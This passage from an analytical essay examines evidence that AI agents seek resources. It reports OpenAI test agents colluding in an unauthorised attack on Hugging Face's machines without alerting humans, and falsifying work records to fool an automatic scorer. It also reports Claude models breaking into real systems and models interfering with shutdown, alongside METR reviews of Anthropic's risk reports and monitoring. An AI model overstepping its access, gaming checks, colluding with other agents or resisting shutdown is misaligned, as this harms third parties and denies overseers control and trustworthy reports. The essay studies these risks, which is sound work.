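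Most of the agents seem to have given the harm some weight, but too little. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. A second avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had. A third agent summed up its reasons for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

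The agents were less like the one in the thought experiment in how they treated their own survival. Several risked ending their own runs, or ended them on purpose, to get information for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give it up, then agreed because it thought its chance of passing was already close to zero. This fits Bostrom's view of survival as a means that an agent will give up when something else serves its goal better. It also fits his exception for software with many copies.

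But such sacrifices are hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own test. The agents may have adopted a shared goal, or they may have been following a habit. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some cases. OpenAI has also said that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

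The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. That looks more like what Cotra calls playing the training game than like deceptive alignment, in which a model has a long-term plan to protect a secret goal.

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. This weakens their conclusions. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out, and they didn't check the classification of motives in detail.

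In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports Goal Pursuit better than any laboratory questionnaire does. Agents sought access and information because these seemed useful, to the detriment of a company unrelated to their task. The incident doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents' reported motives were mostly about passing a test, and the investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

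In some smaller experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down before they finished a task. Critics attribute these results to unclear instructions about which order took priority.

### Low risk from limited ability

Like OpenAI's agents, Claude models have attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. In each case, the instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

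If a model believes it is attacking an imaginary company, the attack is weak evidence of how it would treat a real one. However, Anthropic doesn't treat the mistake as the whole explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames Anthropic's own security practices, but also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

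Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious as the four. It first discarded records without signs of internet access, which a model needs to break into a real company, leaving 9.2 million for closer review. The discarded records show very little about what those models would have done with internet access, so the results don't establish a rate of four in 481 million.

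Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

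The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the reviewers say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

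The reason for the low risk matters more here than the verdict. In the inequality, a weak system holds back because its attempt would probably fail, which makes q low and C high, whereas a system that cares about people holds back because H is high. Greater ability raises q and lowers C but need not change H. If METR is right about why the July models were safe, their good record is not enough to show that more capable successors will be safe too.

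Those limits may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined whether the July models could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's case also rests partly on its experience with earlier models, which it takes as a sign that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. The same report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be least useful when people most needed it. Tests of the new models may not make up for this. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment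 test behaves well in general or has merely learned to do well on such tests.

### Separating scale, rewards and tools

In the strongest systems, developers have increased computing power, training on rewards, and access to tools at the same time. Each change could make a system more likely to seek resources, and the available evidence separates their effects only in some cases.

The evidence on model size is the weakest. Perez and colleagues compared larger and smaller models, but they measured answers to questions. In the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. Those shares depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started, so they don't by themselves show a large difference between the two models. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the unreleased model, which it described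 internally as "highly persistent". Even if that model was more inclined to attack, outsiders can't tell whether size or training made it so.

Inference compute had clearer effects. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, and the longest-running ones organised work for hundreds of others. Together the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. But agents with smaller budgets cheated too. One of them set up the main message board, then handed its research to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed many of the others. A larger budget seems to have given an agent more opportunity to act on its inclinations, more than it changed them.

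The silent teacher is the best-controlled evidence about training on rewards, but it comes from a weak model with an artificial goal. The large incidents involved much stronger models, but there were no versions trained without rewards to compare them with. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety, which suggests they consider it part of the problem. Even if incidents become rarer, that won't prove that training on rewards caused them, because slower training also makes models less capable, and both companies have tightened security at the same time.

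Without tools, the models in these incidents could have planned attacks but not carried them out, because they could only have written answers for a person to read. It is less clear how tools affect a model's inclinations. A system that learns to act through a computer sees that its choices affect things outside its own calculations, which Cohen and Hutter's planner never gets to observe. A model with that experience may keep treating its words as actions after its developers take the tools away, while a base model that has only just received tools may treat them as another kind of text to imitate.

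The lack of any similar incident involving a pure predictor is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Cohen and Hutter's argument predicts this absence, but a predictor with no tools would leave no break-in even if the argument were wrong. Any steering would have to show up in its answers, such as a forecast slightly more alarming than the evidence supports or advice that favours a larger computer. To find it, researchers would need enough questions with independently verifiable answers to tell a consistent slant from ordinary error.
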